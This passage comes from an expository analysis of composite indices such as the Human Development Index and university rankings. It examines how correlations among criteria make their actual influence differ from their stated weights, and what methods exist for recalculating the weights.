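Only Paruolo and colleagues report d_m, the largest gap between a criterion's relative weight and its relative correlation ratio. The last four values are calculated from the shares and ratios in the other two audits.

Some of Paruolo and colleagues' figures conflict, in both the preprint and the journal article. The d_m for the 2010 Human Development Index is 0.02 in their conclusion but 0.07 in their table of results, and the d_m for the Sustainable Society Index is 0.86 in the conclusion but 0.91 in the table. The correlation ratios in their other tables produce 0.07 and 0.91, so those are the values given above. The influences of two pillars of the Sustainable Society Index are also 67% and 9% in the text but 0.64 and 0.06 in the table. The percentages would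 produce a d_m of about 0.87, close to the conclusion's 0.86, so the figures in the text are probably from an earlier round of estimates. The African index has 48 countries in the text and 53 in the tables.

### Strongly correlated criteria

The 2009 Human Development Index gave life expectancy and GDP per capita a weight of 1/3 each, adult literacy 2/9 and enrolment in education 1/9. Enrolment had a third of GDP's weight, but its correlation ratio was 0.81, close to GDP's 0.84. The ratios for life expectancy and literacy were 0.80 and 0.78. Countries that did well on one criterion usually did well on the others, so any of the four predicted the index about equally well. Paruolo and colleagues describe the weights in such cases as "little more than cosmetic".

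A simplified case shows why. Suppose that all the criteria are standardised and that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The covariance of criterion i with the composite is then

cov(xᵢ, y) = wᵢ + ρ(1 − wᵢ)

because the criterion's own weight counts in full and the weights of all the others count ρ times. The importance of one criterion relative to another is the square of the ratio of their covariances. With weights of 1/9 and 1/3, that is 0.11 if the criteria are uncorrelated. If ρ is 0.74, the average correlation in the 2009 index, it is 0.87. Even a criterion with a weight of zero would have 80% of GDP's importance by this measure.

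The Shanghai ranking has a similar pattern, with an average correlation of 0.68 between its criteria. Articles in the main science and social science citation indices have a weight of 0.20 and a correlation ratio of 0.70, while academic performance per member of staff has a weight of 0.10 and a higher ratio, 0.76. The ranking's d_m of 0.36 comes from comparing academic performance with articles in *Nature* and *Science*, which have a weight of 0.20 and the highest ratio, 0.88. The strong influence of academic performance isn't surprising, because the developers calculate it by averaging the other five criteria and dividing by the number of staff, so it repeats much of the information already in the index.

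The Resource Governance Index is a cleaner test because its developers, the Revenue Watch Institute, considered one criterion twice as important as each of the others. They gave Reporting Practices a weight of 0.4 and gave 0.2 each to the legal setting, safeguards and quality controls, and the general political environment. The measured shares of influence were 0.303 for Reporting Practices, 0.276 for safeguards, 0.211 for the environment and 0.209 for the legal setting, so Reporting Practices was only 10% more influential than safeguards. For all four criteria, Becker and colleagues found that the correlated part of the influence was larger than the uncorrelated part, and the intervals around their estimates were narrow.

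In the Global Competitiveness Index, the mismatch between weight and influence appears at the level of the sub-indices. The 2018 edition weights its twelve pillars equally, so each of the two sub-indices with four pillars has a weight of 1/3, and each of the two with only two pillars has a weight of 1/6. Their correlation ratios are nevertheless almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.88 for the larger sub-indices and 0.88 and 0.90 for the smaller ones. The 2017 edition had three sub-indices, with ratios of 0.91 to 0.96.

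Olczyk and colleagues conclude that correlations, not weights, determine the influence of the sub-indices. The ratios support this, but their split into correlated and uncorrelated parts needs some caution. They describe some uncorrelated parts as negative, which a ratio of variances can't be. They also report an uncorrelated part of 0.104 for human capital, one of the smaller sub-indices. With a weight of 1/6, human capital would need a standard deviation almost twice that of the whole index to reach this figure, which seems unlikely.

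Strong correlation between criteria helps developers because disputes about the weights matter less. *Fallacies of rankings and ratings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) summarises an earlier test of the two university rankings. Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli had recalculated each ranking many times, leaving out one criterion at a time and varying the weighting method and the way of combining the criteria. In the Shanghai ranking, 54 of the 503 universities had a published rank outside the range that contained 99% of their simulated ranks. In the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, where the average correlation is only 0.24, 250 of 400 did.

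Foster, McGillivray and Seth show mathematically in *Composite Indices* that the share of robust comparisons between units is linked to how closely the criteria are associated. They examine this link in the Human Development Index, the Index of Economic Freedom and the Environmental Performance Index. They also discuss its implications for redundancy, since criteria that agree closely may not all be needed.

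Some units' ranks can change a lot even when correlations are high. The University of California, San Francisco, came 18th in the Shanghai ranking, but its simulated ranks ranged from 6th to 100th. The changes affected universities in the middle of the table much more than those at the top.

### Did the Human Development Index improve?

The value of d_m fell from 0.63 in 2009 to 0.07 in 2010, and the 2013 slides describe the 2010 index as more coherent. The 2010 version multiplied life expectancy, education and income instead of adding them, but the three parts were just as balanced when Paruolo and colleagues added the 2010 scores.

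Much of the fall seems to come from measuring at different levels, with four unequally weighted criteria for 2009 and three equally weighted pillars for 2010. The 2009 index also had three equally weighted pillars, because literacy and enrolment together had a weight of 1/3.

The published figures are enough to estimate d_m for those 2009 pillars. Literacy and enrolment each had a squared correlation of 0.77 with the index, and their correlation with each other was at least 0.70. The squared correlation of a combined education pillar must therefore lie between 0.77 and 0.91, depending on how much each varied. The squared correlations for life expectancy and GDP were 0.80 and 0.85, so d_m would have been about 0.12 at most. The 2009 index was already fairly balanced across its pillars, and it departed from its weights mainly within education.

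### Weakly and negatively correlated criteria

When the correlations are uneven, criteria that correlate with many others gain influence and isolated ones lose it. In the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, the ratio of teachers to students, the main measure of teaching, had a weight of 0.20 but a measured share of 0.09. Citations per member of staff had the same weight and a share of 0.17. The opinions of employers had a weight of only 0.10 but a share of 0.24, presumably because employers and academics often admire the same universities. Together, the surveys of employers and academics had a weight of 0.50 and a share of 0.61.

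Paruolo and colleagues take this as indirect support for the complaint that the surveys have a linguistic bias. The evidence for that is weak, because the two surveys would also agree if both groups were good judges of universities, and the correlation ratio is consistent with both explanations.

The Index of African Governance, which Harvard's Kennedy School developed, gives its five pillars equal weights. The pillar on the rule of law, transparency and corruption has a correlation ratio of 0.76, and the other four have between 0.50 and 0.63. The participation and human rights pillar has no statistically significant correlation with three of the other pillars. The small number of countries makes the estimates uncertain, so the order of the four pillars with lower ratios probably doesn't mean much.

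Negative correlations have a stronger effect. The Sustainable Society Index gives its pillars on the sustainable use of resources and on a "sustainable world" a weight of 2/7 each, but their correlation ratios are 0.64 and 0.06 respectively. Paruolo and colleagues attribute the gap to negative correlations between the pillars, which reach −0.62. Countries that do well on some parts of sustainability tend to do badly on others.

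A pillar with a large weight can lose nearly all its influence in this way. Its covariance with the index has two parts, one from its own weight and one from its covariance with the rest of the index. For a standardised pillar with a weight of 2/7, the first part is 0.29. If the weighted sum of the other pillars has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.57 with this pillar, the second part is −0.29 and the two cancel. The pillar then has no linear relationship with countries' overall scores.

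Estimates of d_m for the Sustainable Society Index range from 0.38 to 0.98, depending on how smooth the fitted curves are. Its developers discussed the problem with the auditors, who considered the 2010 edition much better.

The Good Country Index helps isolate the effect of correlation. Its developers rank 125 countries on each of seven components and average the ranks. Apart from ties, all seven rankings have the same spread, so differences in variance can't explain why some components have more influence than others.

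| Component | Weight | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and knowledge | 0.143 | 0.187 |
| Culture | 0.143 | 0.235 |
| International peace and security | 0.143 | 0.017 |
| World order | 0.143 | 0.235 |
| Planet and climate | 0.143 | 0.122 |
| Prosperity and equality | 0.143 | 0.090 |
| Health and wellbeing | 0.143 | 0.115 |

Culture has almost fourteen times the share of peace and security. It correlates at 0.78 with science and 0.65 with world order, while peace and security correlates negatively with all six other components. The fitted curve for peace slopes slightly downwards, so countries that do better on peace tend to do slightly worse on the index as a whole. A reader who looked for peaceful countries at the top of this ranking would be misled. An individual country still benefits from improving on peace, because moving up seven places on that component improves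 its average rank by one.

An indicator that is merely uncorrelated with the others also has little influence in an index with many parts. The 2013 slides include an audit of the 2012 Environmental Performance Index, which covered 132 countries with 22 indicators in ten policy categories. The auditors found that forestry and marine indicators were "silent", meaning that they had almost no influence on the index. They also found the index relatively balanced between its two main objectives, which had weights of 30% and 70%, compared with 50% each in 2010.

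### Skewed scores

The criteria in the Water Retention Index do not influence the score in proportion to their weights, even though the criteria are only weakly correlated. The index gives equal weights to five criteria: interception by vegetation, storage in surface water bodies, storage in soil, seepage to groundwater, and the slope of the land. It then multiplies the result by a factor for ground sealed by roads and buildings.

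Becker and colleagues measured a share of the influence of 0.313 for slope, 0.238 for soil, 0.231 for vegetation, 0.122 for surface water and 0.096 for groundwater. Slope had more than three times the influence of groundwater. The scores on every criterion were strongly skewed, with most catchments close together and a few far from the rest.

Skewed criteria can have very different variances even when they cover the same range. If the criteria were uncorrelated, the measured shares would imply that slope has a standard deviation about 1.8 times that of groundwater. This is a rough estimate because the criteria are correlated to some degree and the sealing factor also affects the scores.

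Criteria with skewed scores don't always lose influence. In the Shanghai ranking, only 135 of the 503 universities score above zero for Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals among their staff. That criterion still has a correlation ratio of 0.72, since the universities with prizewinners also do well on most other criteria.

### Auditing during development

Most of these audits came after publication, when the developers could only correct the next edition. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) makes such checks part of its yearly work on the Global Innovation Index. According to its *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), the team checks whether the indicators fit their groups, looks for redundant information and treats pairs of very highly correlated variables as a single indicator. It uses the weights as scaling coefficients, set to balance the influence of the parts and not to state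 how important each one is. The team also sends the index to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for outside review.

The Joint Research Centre (2025) concluded that each sub-pillar of the 2025 index contributes similarly to the variation within its pillar. It also found that every published rank lay within a 90% interval from simulations that varied the weights, the treatment of missing data and the formula at pillar level. This suggests that developers can avoid large gaps between stated weights and actual influence if they measure influence while choosing the weights. However, the sub-pillar result applies only within each pillar, and a balanced pillar can still have too much or too little influence on the whole index.

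### How much depends on the measure

Unequal weights alone can produce a d_m of up to 0.25, because correlation ratios scale with the square of the weight. In these indices, though, comparing the ratios with unsquared weights, as the audits do, understates the gaps, because most of the lighter criteria have much higher correlation ratios than their squared weights would imply.

| Index | d_m against the weights | d_m against the squared weights |
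|---|---|---|
| Shanghai ranking | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Resource Governance Index | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Global Competitiveness Index 4.0 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The convention does not affect the four indices with equal weights, or the Sustainable Society Index, whose largest gap is between two pillars with the same weight.

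Paruolo and colleagues conclude that the Shanghai ranking is statistically more consistent with its stated targets than the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking. The difference is small (0.36 for Shanghai against 0.42), and the ranges across different bandwidths overlap (0.26 to 0.50 and 0.29 to 0.55). Against the squared weights, the two rankings are practically tied.

Choosing a different measure of influence changes the results much more. All three audits use the correlation ratio, which includes the variation a criterion shares with the others. The covariance share instead divides the composite's variance among the criteria. One can estimate it from the published squared correlations by assuming that the rescaled criteria have similar spreads.

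| Criterion | Weight | Share of the correlation ratios | Estimated covariance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human Development Index, 2009** | | | |
| Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Enrolment | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| GDP per capita | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| ***Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, 2008** | | | |
| Opinion of academics | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
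| Opinion of employers | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Teachers per student | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Citations per member of staff | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| International staff | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| International students | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

On this estimate, the weights of the 2009 Human Development Index almost exactly match each component's share of the index's variance. Enrolment accounts for about 11% of the variance, in line with its weight, but it also predicts the index nearly as well as GDP does. Its weight therefore reflects its importance if importance means share of variance, but not if it means predictive power.

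The case against the university ranking holds up better. By both measures, the ratio of teachers to students has less influence than its weight, and the two opinion surveys together have more than 60% of the influence. But the employer survey's influence is no longer out of line with its weight. In the Good Country Index, peace and security would have a slightly negative covariance share because its curve slopes downwards, so the finding that it has little influence doesn't depend on the measure either.

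### What the audits can't establish

An audit compares measured influence with a target, and the target is often a guess. If the developers haven't said how important each criterion should be, the auditors use the weights as the target. Paruolo and colleagues mention that the United Nations might have given enrolment a low weight and GDP a high one to make them equally influential, but they found no statement of this in the index's documentation. If that was the intention, the 2009 index came close to its target and a d_m of 0.63 is misleading. The Resource Governance Index avoids most of this doubt because its developers explicitly considered one criterion twice as important, although they didn't define importance as a share of variance.

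The results also apply only to the units audited, because the same formula can give a criterion a lot of influence in one group of countries and almost none in another. For example, adult literacy varies widely across the world but very little among rich countries, so it would have little influence in an index that covered only rich countries. Paruolo and colleagues left out 40 of the 182 countries in the 2009 Human Development Index because literacy figures were missing for some of them, and the ratios might be different with all 182.

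A criterion's influence can also change over time. Olczyk and colleagues say auditors need to repeat the analysis for every edition because the spreads and correlations change from year to year. They add that nobody has established how low a criterion's influence must be before it counts as "mute", or how large a gap between stated weight and influence must be before developers should act.

The ten indices aren't a random sample. Becker and colleagues chose the Resource Governance Index and the Good Country Index because they attract media attention and may affect policy, and the Water Retention Index because its thousands of catchments suited one of their methods. The audits are good evidence that large gaps occur in well-known indices, but they can't show how common such gaps are among the hundreds of other indices.

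## Recalculating weights to reach an intended importance

Developers who find a gap between their stated weights and the measured influence of the criteria can try to close it by deciding how important each criterion should be, then calculating the nominal weights that would produce that importance. Paruolo and colleagues call this the inverse problem. It has an exact solution if every criterion has a straight-line relationship with the composite, but for many real indices the solution includes negative weights.

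### The formula

The dean's second index, in which only teaching and administration are correlated (at 0.7), is an easy place to start. She wants all three standardised criteria to have the same correlation with the composite. Because their standard deviations are equal, they then also have the same covariance with it, c:

publications: w₁ = c

teaching: w₂ + 0.7w₃ = c

administration: 0.7w₂ + w₃ = c

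The last two equations give w₂ = w₃ = c/1.7. The weights have to add up to 1, so c is 0.46. Publications get a weight of 0.46 and the other two criteria get 0.27 each. All three then have a squared correlation of 0.46 with the composite.

In the general case, let zᵢ be the correlation that criterion i should have with the composite, as a multiple of criterion 1's correlation. Criterion i's intended importance relative to criterion 1, measured by squared correlations, is zᵢ². A criterion meant to be half as important as criterion 1 therefore has zᵢ = √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

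The covariance of criterion i with the composite is the sum of each weight times the covariance between criterion i and the criterion with that weight. In matrix notation, the list of these covariances is Σw, where w is the list of weights and Σ is the table of all the variances and covariances. Each correlation is one of these covariances divided by σᵢ, the criterion's standard deviation, and by the composite's standard deviation, which is the same for every criterion and drops out of the comparison. The correlations are in the intended proportions when

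Σw = c t, where tᵢ = zᵢσᵢ

and c is the same number for every criterion. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix, gives the weights:

w = c Σ⁻¹t

The value of c follows from the requirement that the weights add up to 1.

If no criterion is an exact weighted sum of the others, Σ has an inverse, and each value of c gives exactly one set of weights. Exactly one value of c makes these weights add up to 1, unless the entries of Σ⁻¹t add up to zero, in which case none does. Paruolo and colleagues conclude that if any of the resulting weights is negative, no set of positive weights can reach the target.

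That conclusion needs a qualification, because importance is a squared correlation, so a criterion can meet its target with either a positive or a negative correlation with the composite. In the city index, economic output and air quality have a correlation of −0.6. Suppose the developers want air quality to have a quarter of the squared correlation of output. Weights of 0.54 for output and 0.46 for air quality achieve this, but so do weights of 0.875 and 0.125. Cities with clean air tend to score higher on the index with the first pair and lower with the second. The proof considers only positive correlations, which excludes the second pair. With three or more criteria, positive weights can occasionally reach a squared target even when the formula gives a negative weight, but then at least one criterion is negatively correlated with the composite, which the developers presumably don't want.

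### Why some targets are out of reach

With two standardised criteria, the formula is short enough to show where the negative weights come from. Let r be the correlation between the criteria and z the intended correlation of the second with the composite relative to the first, with z at most 1. The covariances with the composite are w₁ + rw₂ and rw₁ + w₂. The target is

rw₁ + w₂ = z(w₁ + rw₂)

and rearranging it gives

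w₁ : w₂ = (1 − rz) : (z − r)

The first term is always positive, but the second is negative whenever z is smaller than r. If z equals r, the second criterion has a weight of zero, so the composite is just the first criterion, and the second still has a correlation of r with it. Any positive weight would raise the second criterion's correlation with the composite relative to the first's. With positive weights, the second criterion's squared correlation therefore can't be less than r² times that of the first.

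The table gives the weights for a correlation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Intended importance of criterion 2 relative to criterion 1 (z²) | Weights if r = 0.3 | Weights if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 0.64 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 1.00 and 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 and 0.34 | 1.27 and −0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 and 0.19 | 2.00 and −1.00 |

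If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and neither weight is negative, the second has at least 64% of the first one's importance. Developers who want one criterion to be half as important as the other by this measure need a correlation of 0.71 or less between them.

With three criteria, even equal importance can be impossible without a negative weight. Suppose A and C correlate at 0.2 with each other and B correlates at 0.7 with both. An equally weighted composite of A and C alone correlates more strongly with B than with A or C. To correlate equally with all three, the composite needs weights of 0.75 for A, 0.75 for C and −0.5 for B.

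### What happened with published indices

Paruolo and colleagues applied the formula to five of their six indices, using the ratios of the stated weights as the target. They left out the 2010 Human Development Index because it was already balanced and multiplies its components. Reaching the target required negative weights in the two university rankings, the 2009 Human Development Index and the Index of African Governance.

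The weights in the 2009 Human Development Index would have to change a lot to give the criteria their intended importance. As before, a simplified calculation standardises the four criteria and gives every pair the average correlation of 0.74. Enrolment was meant to have a third of GDP's squared correlation with the index. Under these assumptions, the formula gives weights of about 0.80 each for life expectancy and GDP, 0.13 for literacy and −0.74 for enrolment. If the target were the squares of the stated weights, literacy would need a negative weight too.

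The African index gave its five pillars equal weights, so its target was equal importance, but reaching that target still required a negative weight. The cause may be the same as in the example of A, B and C, because the pillar on the rule of law and corruption was clearly more influential than the others.

The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which had the largest discrepancy of the six.

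| Pillar | Stated weight | Recalculated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Personal development | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Healthy environment | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Well-balanced society | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Sustainable use of resources | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Sustainable world | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Positive weights could fix the worst index but none of the milder cases. Strong positive correlations put a target out of reach, and several of the worst index's pillars are negatively correlated. In the two-criterion formula, a negative r makes z − r larger, so the second criterion only needs a bigger weight.

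The new weights also change the trade-off rates. To make up for a lost point on "sustainable world", a country would need about 2.6 points on the use of resources, compared with one under the stated weights.

The formula balances only the squared correlations. For personal development, the squared correlation with the original index was 0.05 but the correlation ratio was 0.14, because the relationship is curved. The recalculated weights might therefore miss the target if the developers measured importance by the correlation ratio.

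### Searching for weights when relationships are curved

Becker and colleagues replaced the formula with a numerical search that allows for nonlinear relationships between the criteria and the composite. Starting from a set of weights, the search calculates the composite, fits a curve relating it to each criterion, and calculates each criterion's share of the sum of the correlation ratios. It then looks for the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between these shares and the intended ones.

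They used the Nelder-Mead method, which keeps several trial sets of weights at once. At each step it usually replaces the worst set with a new one on the opposite side of the others, and when this stops helping, it moves the sets closer together. Each trial set needs a new curve for every criterion, so they fitted the curves with splines.

Unlike the formula, the search is not guaranteed to find a solution, and there may be more than one. Becker and colleagues point out that the result is easy to check by looking at the correlation ratios it produces, and they found a solution in all their test cases.

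*Composite Indicator Analysis and Optimization (CIAO) Tool* (Lindén, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) describes software that runs this search. Users can allow negative weights or require all weights to be positive. They can run the search once from the current weights, which the guide recommends in most cases, or repeat it from many random starting points.

#### The Resource Governance Index

The search exactly reached the target for the Resource Governance Index, a double share for reporting practices, with the weights in the third column.

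| Component | Stated weight and target share | Weight if negatives are allowed | Share if all weights must be positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal setting | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.187 |
| Reporting practices | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.372 |
| Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | −0.46 | 0.255 |
| Enabling environment | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.185 |

When Becker and colleagues required positive weights, the search put almost all the weight on reporting practices, one of the four components. The index was then little more than a ranking by reporting practices, yet safeguards still had 0.255/0.372 = 0.69 times as much influence as reporting practices. This fits the two-criterion limit, since 0.69 is the square of 0.83 and the strongest correlation between any two components was 0.82.

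Becker and colleagues describe the positive weights as a slight improvement on the original ones. The d_m statistic falls from 0.41 to about 0.19, which is more than a slight improvement, but this requires dropping three quarters of the index's components.

With the positive weights, South Africa fell 31 places out of 58 and Algeria rose 18. Near the top, Peru gained seven places, Brazil lost six and Colombia lost five, while the United States (Gulf of Mexico) replaced Norway in first place. Becker and colleagues suggest that these shifts are a credible lower bound on the uncertainty in the ranking, since they don't reflect other choices, such as how to fill in missing data. The shifts may overstate the uncertainty due to the weights, because hardly anyone would propose judging a country's governance by its reporting practices alone.

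#### The Good Country Index

The target for the Good Country Index was equal influence for its seven components. The search reached this target with negative weights for culture and for international peace and security.

The negative weight for culture makes sense, because culture correlates strongly with other components and already had too much influence. The negative weight for peace is harder to explain. Becker and colleagues attribute it to the strong negative correlations between peace and the other components, but in the two-criterion formula a negative correlation leads to a larger positive weight. The weight for peace is probably negative because the correlation ratio ignores direction. A negative weight makes the slight downward slope of the curve for peace steeper, which raises its correlation ratio just as an upward slope would. If so, the recalculated index reaches the target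 by ranking peaceful countries lower.

When negative weights were not allowed, culture, peace and world order had weights at or near zero. Peace had a share of 0.055, and the other six components had shares between 0.149 and 0.163. Becker and colleagues say that the developers could remove culture, peace and world order if they accepted less influence for peace, because the index would still capture the three components' influence through the correlations. That is reasonable for culture and world order, but peace correlates negatively with the other components, so an index without it would tend to favour less peaceful countries.

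The recalculated weights moved Sudan up 86 places out of 125 and South Africa down 67. Ireland fell from first place to 21st or 22nd (the paper's text and table differ), New Zealand fell from fifth to 20th, and Sweden rose from sixth to first.

#### The Water Retention Index

The criteria in the Water Retention Index are only weakly correlated, and the search found positive weights that gave all five equal influence. Instead of 0.20 each, the weights were 0.29 for groundwater, 0.28 for surface water, 0.17 for vegetation, 0.14 for soil and 0.10 for slope.

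Much of this adjustment only corrects for differences in variance. If the criteria were uncorrelated, the developers could divide each weight by the square root of that criterion's measured share and rescale the results to add to 1. This shortcut gives 0.27, 0.24, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.15 in the same order. The search moved the weights further in the same direction, probably because of the weak correlations, the curved relationships and the factor for sealed ground.

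### The objection to negative weights

A negative weight lowers a country's overall score when the country improves on that criterion. With a weight of −0.46 on safeguards, a country that raised its safeguards score by 10 points and changed nothing else would lose 4.6 points on the Resource Governance Index. It could also improve its position by dismantling its safeguards. No government would accept such an index, which would also contradict the developers' view that safeguards are good.

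Becker and colleagues reply that they don't propose applying the recalculated weights blindly. They see the search as a way to learn how far the current weights are from the target, which weights hardly affect the result, and which criteria the developers could drop. Paruolo and colleagues similarly treat a negative weight as evidence that the target can't be reached with these data, so that developers can set a different target.

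This is a good answer for negative weights. If safeguards need a weight of −0.46, safeguards and reporting are too closely correlated for one to predict the index half as well as the other. The developers can learn this from the calculation without publishing the weight.

Dropping criteria is riskier, because it assumes that the correlations will last. If safeguards no longer counted towards the score, some governments might put less effort into them, and reporting practices would become a worse guide to safeguards. Recalculating an index from old data can't show this effect, because the countries in the data were responding to the old weights, if they were responding to the index at all.

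Paruolo and colleagues suggest other options for developers who can't reach the importance they intended. Developers can publish the measured importance of each criterion next to its weight, try several weighting schemes and choose the one with the smallest gap between intended and measured importance, or keep negatively correlated pillars out of a single index. They can also compare countries in pairs instead of adding up the criteria.

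### The same formula with a different name

In 2026, Beauducel and Kock published a formula for what they call purely analytic composites, whose weights compensate for the correlations among the criteria. The composite is zR⁻¹W divided by its standard deviation, where z is the standardised scores, R is the table of correlations among the criteria, and W holds the intended relative correlations between the criteria and the composite. For standardised criteria, these are the weights that Paruolo and colleagues had derived, except that they are scaled to give the composite a variance of 1 and don't have to add up to 1.

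Beauducel and Kock also ran their simulation with equal weights, and the formula gave all five criteria the same correlation with the composite in each of six populations. The algebra guarantees that result, so the simulation illustrates the formula but does not test it independently. The simulation used the correlations of whole populations, so it can't show how well weights calculated from 50 or 100 countries would work on next year's scores. Beauducel and Kock also don't discuss negative weights, although their formula produces them under the same conditions. When the criteria are so strongly correlated that the matrix is nearly impossible to invert, their computer script adds a tiny amount to the matrix's diagonal. This avoids an error message, but the weights can still be extreme.

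Beauducel and Kock suggest using the method for exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds that trade on a stock exchange and often follow an index. A fund with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds may get far more than 60% of its risk from the shares, and they argue that their formula would let designers set the risk contributions exactly. But the formula sets squared correlations, while in finance an asset's contribution to risk usually means its covariance share, which can be very different. In the dean's index with weights of 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27, all three criteria have the same squared correlation with the composite, but their covariance shares are 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. A negative weight in a fund would also mean betting against the asset, which many funds don't do.

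The covariance share is in fact an easier target. With two standardised criteria, suppose the second should have a share s times as large as the first. If t is the second weight divided by the first, the condition is

t² + rt = s(1 + rt), or t² + r(1 − s)t − s = 0

The product of the two solutions is −s, so exactly one is positive for any correlation. For r = 0.8 and a target of one half, t is 0.53 and the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. When importance was measured by squared correlations, the same target required weights of 1.27 and −0.27.

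This extends to any number of criteria if all the target shares sᵢ are positive and no criterion is an exact weighted sum of the others. The expression ½w′Σw − (s₁ ln w₁ + … + sₖ ln wₖ) has a single minimum among positive weights, and at that minimum each weight times its criterion's covariance with the composite equals sᵢ. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 doesn't change the shares. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the estimated covariance shares matched the stated weights, so the weights would have needed almost no change if the developers meant importance in this sense.

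### Letting the data set the target

All the methods so far start from an intended importance. Nguyen (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, instead looks for positive weights that each equal the criterion's own share of importance. The weights and shares change together until they match.

In one test case, with four standardised criteria and correlations between 0.2 and 0.8, the method gives weights of 0.304, 0.387, 0.143 and 0.167. The second criterion gets the largest weight because it has the strongest correlations with the others (0.8, 0.6 and 0.5). These weights would match the measured importance of the criteria, but nobody would have decided that the second criterion should matter most. With two uncorrelated standardised criteria, the method can only give equal weights, because the ratio of their importance is the square of the ratio of their weights, and a positive ratio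 equals its own square only when it is 1.

Nguyen also tested how many units the method needs by drawing 100 random samples at each of seven sizes and comparing the estimated weights with the true solution. The errors became small and stable at about 400 units. In a second test, the criteria had differently shaped distributions and the composite multiplied two of the criteria. The simplest version of the method, which assumes normal distributions, stopped improving at about 400 units, with an average error of roughly 0.016 per weight. Two other versions, which don't assume normal distributions, kept getting more accurate as the samples grew.

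Recalculated weights are sensitive to small errors in the correlations, and most country indices cover far fewer than 400 units. For example, if two criteria have a measured correlation of 0.8 in a sample of 58 units, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.88. If the second criterion should be 80% as important as the first, its weight would be 0.25 at the measured correlation, but 0.35 at the lower end of the interval and 0.07 at the upper end.

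The choice of importance measure matters even more. Nguyen applied the method to the 2018 Human Development Index, which multiplies life expectancy, education and income with equal weights. Their shares of importance were 0.31, 0.34 and 0.34 under a measure that includes the correlations, so the index was close to balanced. Under a measure that counts only the variation each part doesn't share with the others, the shares were 0.15, 0.49 and 0.36. Making the three parts equally important under this second measure requires weights of 0.584 for life expectancy, 0.177 for education and 0.239 for income.

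Life expectancy gets by far the largest weight because it has the least independent variation. A criterion's uncorrelated influence is roughly proportional to w²v, where w is its weight and v is the variance that the other criteria can't predict. If w has to be proportional to that influence, it must be roughly proportional to 1/v. Dividing 1 by each of the three shares above and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.58, 0.18 and 0.24, almost exactly the weights that the search found.

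These weights moved Hong Kong from sixth place to first, Singapore from 12th to fourth and Japan from 20th to tenth. Lebanon and the Maldives rose the most, and Fiji, Ukraine and Russia were among those that fell furthest. Mostly the same countries remained at the bottom. Nguyen and Gigliarano (2024) later measured well-being in European regions in *Weight optimization for composite indicators based on variable importance*.

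The CIAO software can also set weights without a target, by transferring as much information as possible from the criteria to the composite. Lindén, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *A framework based on statistical analysis and stakeholders' preferences to inform weighting*, found that a criterion's capacity to transfer information depends directly on how strongly it correlates with the others. They tried both matching a target and maximising the transfer on an index of how resilient energy systems are. Maximising the transfer makes an index more consistent, but it doesn't show whether the criteria deserve their resulting influence.

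### Weights of 0.5 and 1

The Global Innovation Index uses a much simpler method to balance its parts. According to Becker and colleagues, its developers have used only two scaling coefficients, 0.5 and 1, since the 2012 edition. The method is easy to explain to the public and can't produce a negative weight.

It also can't hit a target exactly, because a group of five indicators allows only 31 different weightings (giving every indicator 0.5 is the same as giving every indicator 1). That is few enough to try them all. If the dean gave publications a weight of 1 and teaching and administration 0.5 each, the rescaled weights would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The squared correlations would be 0.54 for publications and 0.39 for each of the other two, compared with 0.23 and 0.66 under equal weights. Publications would go from about a third of teaching's importance to 1.4 times as much, which is much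 closer to equal.

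## Whether a weight should express influence or a trade-off rate

The audits compare each criterion's weight with its measured influence, and a mismatch is a fault only if the developers meant the weight to express influence. Paruolo et al. and Becker et al. think they did. Developers ask experts how important each criterion is and publish the answers as weights, so readers have good reason to expect that a criterion with twice the weight matters twice as much.

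Others hold that a weight in a weighted sum is only a trade-off rate. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019), in *Step 6*, a set of European Commission training slides, tell developers that a weight sets how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another, and that it doesn't measure importance. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that this rate always equals the ratio of the two criteria's weights and is the same for every country, whatever its scores.

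Paruolo and colleagues agree with Munda and Nardo that weights in a weighted sum measure substitutability, and complain that developers collect them as if they measured importance. Munda and Nardo call this habit a "theoretical inconsistency" and find it in most published indices. To fix it, Paruolo and colleagues would look for weights that give each criterion its intended influence, while Munda and Nardo would ask the experts a different question.

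Munda and Nardo would set weights by asking an expert when two countries are equally good. Suppose the expert judges a country with 0.6 on health and 0.5 on education to be as good as one with 0.5 on health and 0.7 on education, all else equal. Then 0.1 of health is worth 0.2 of education, so health needs twice the weight. If the expert also values education and income equally, point for point, the weights for health, education and income are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. An index with N criteria needs N − 1 such judgments. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than handing out tokens, and that it works only if the scores contain no uncertainty.

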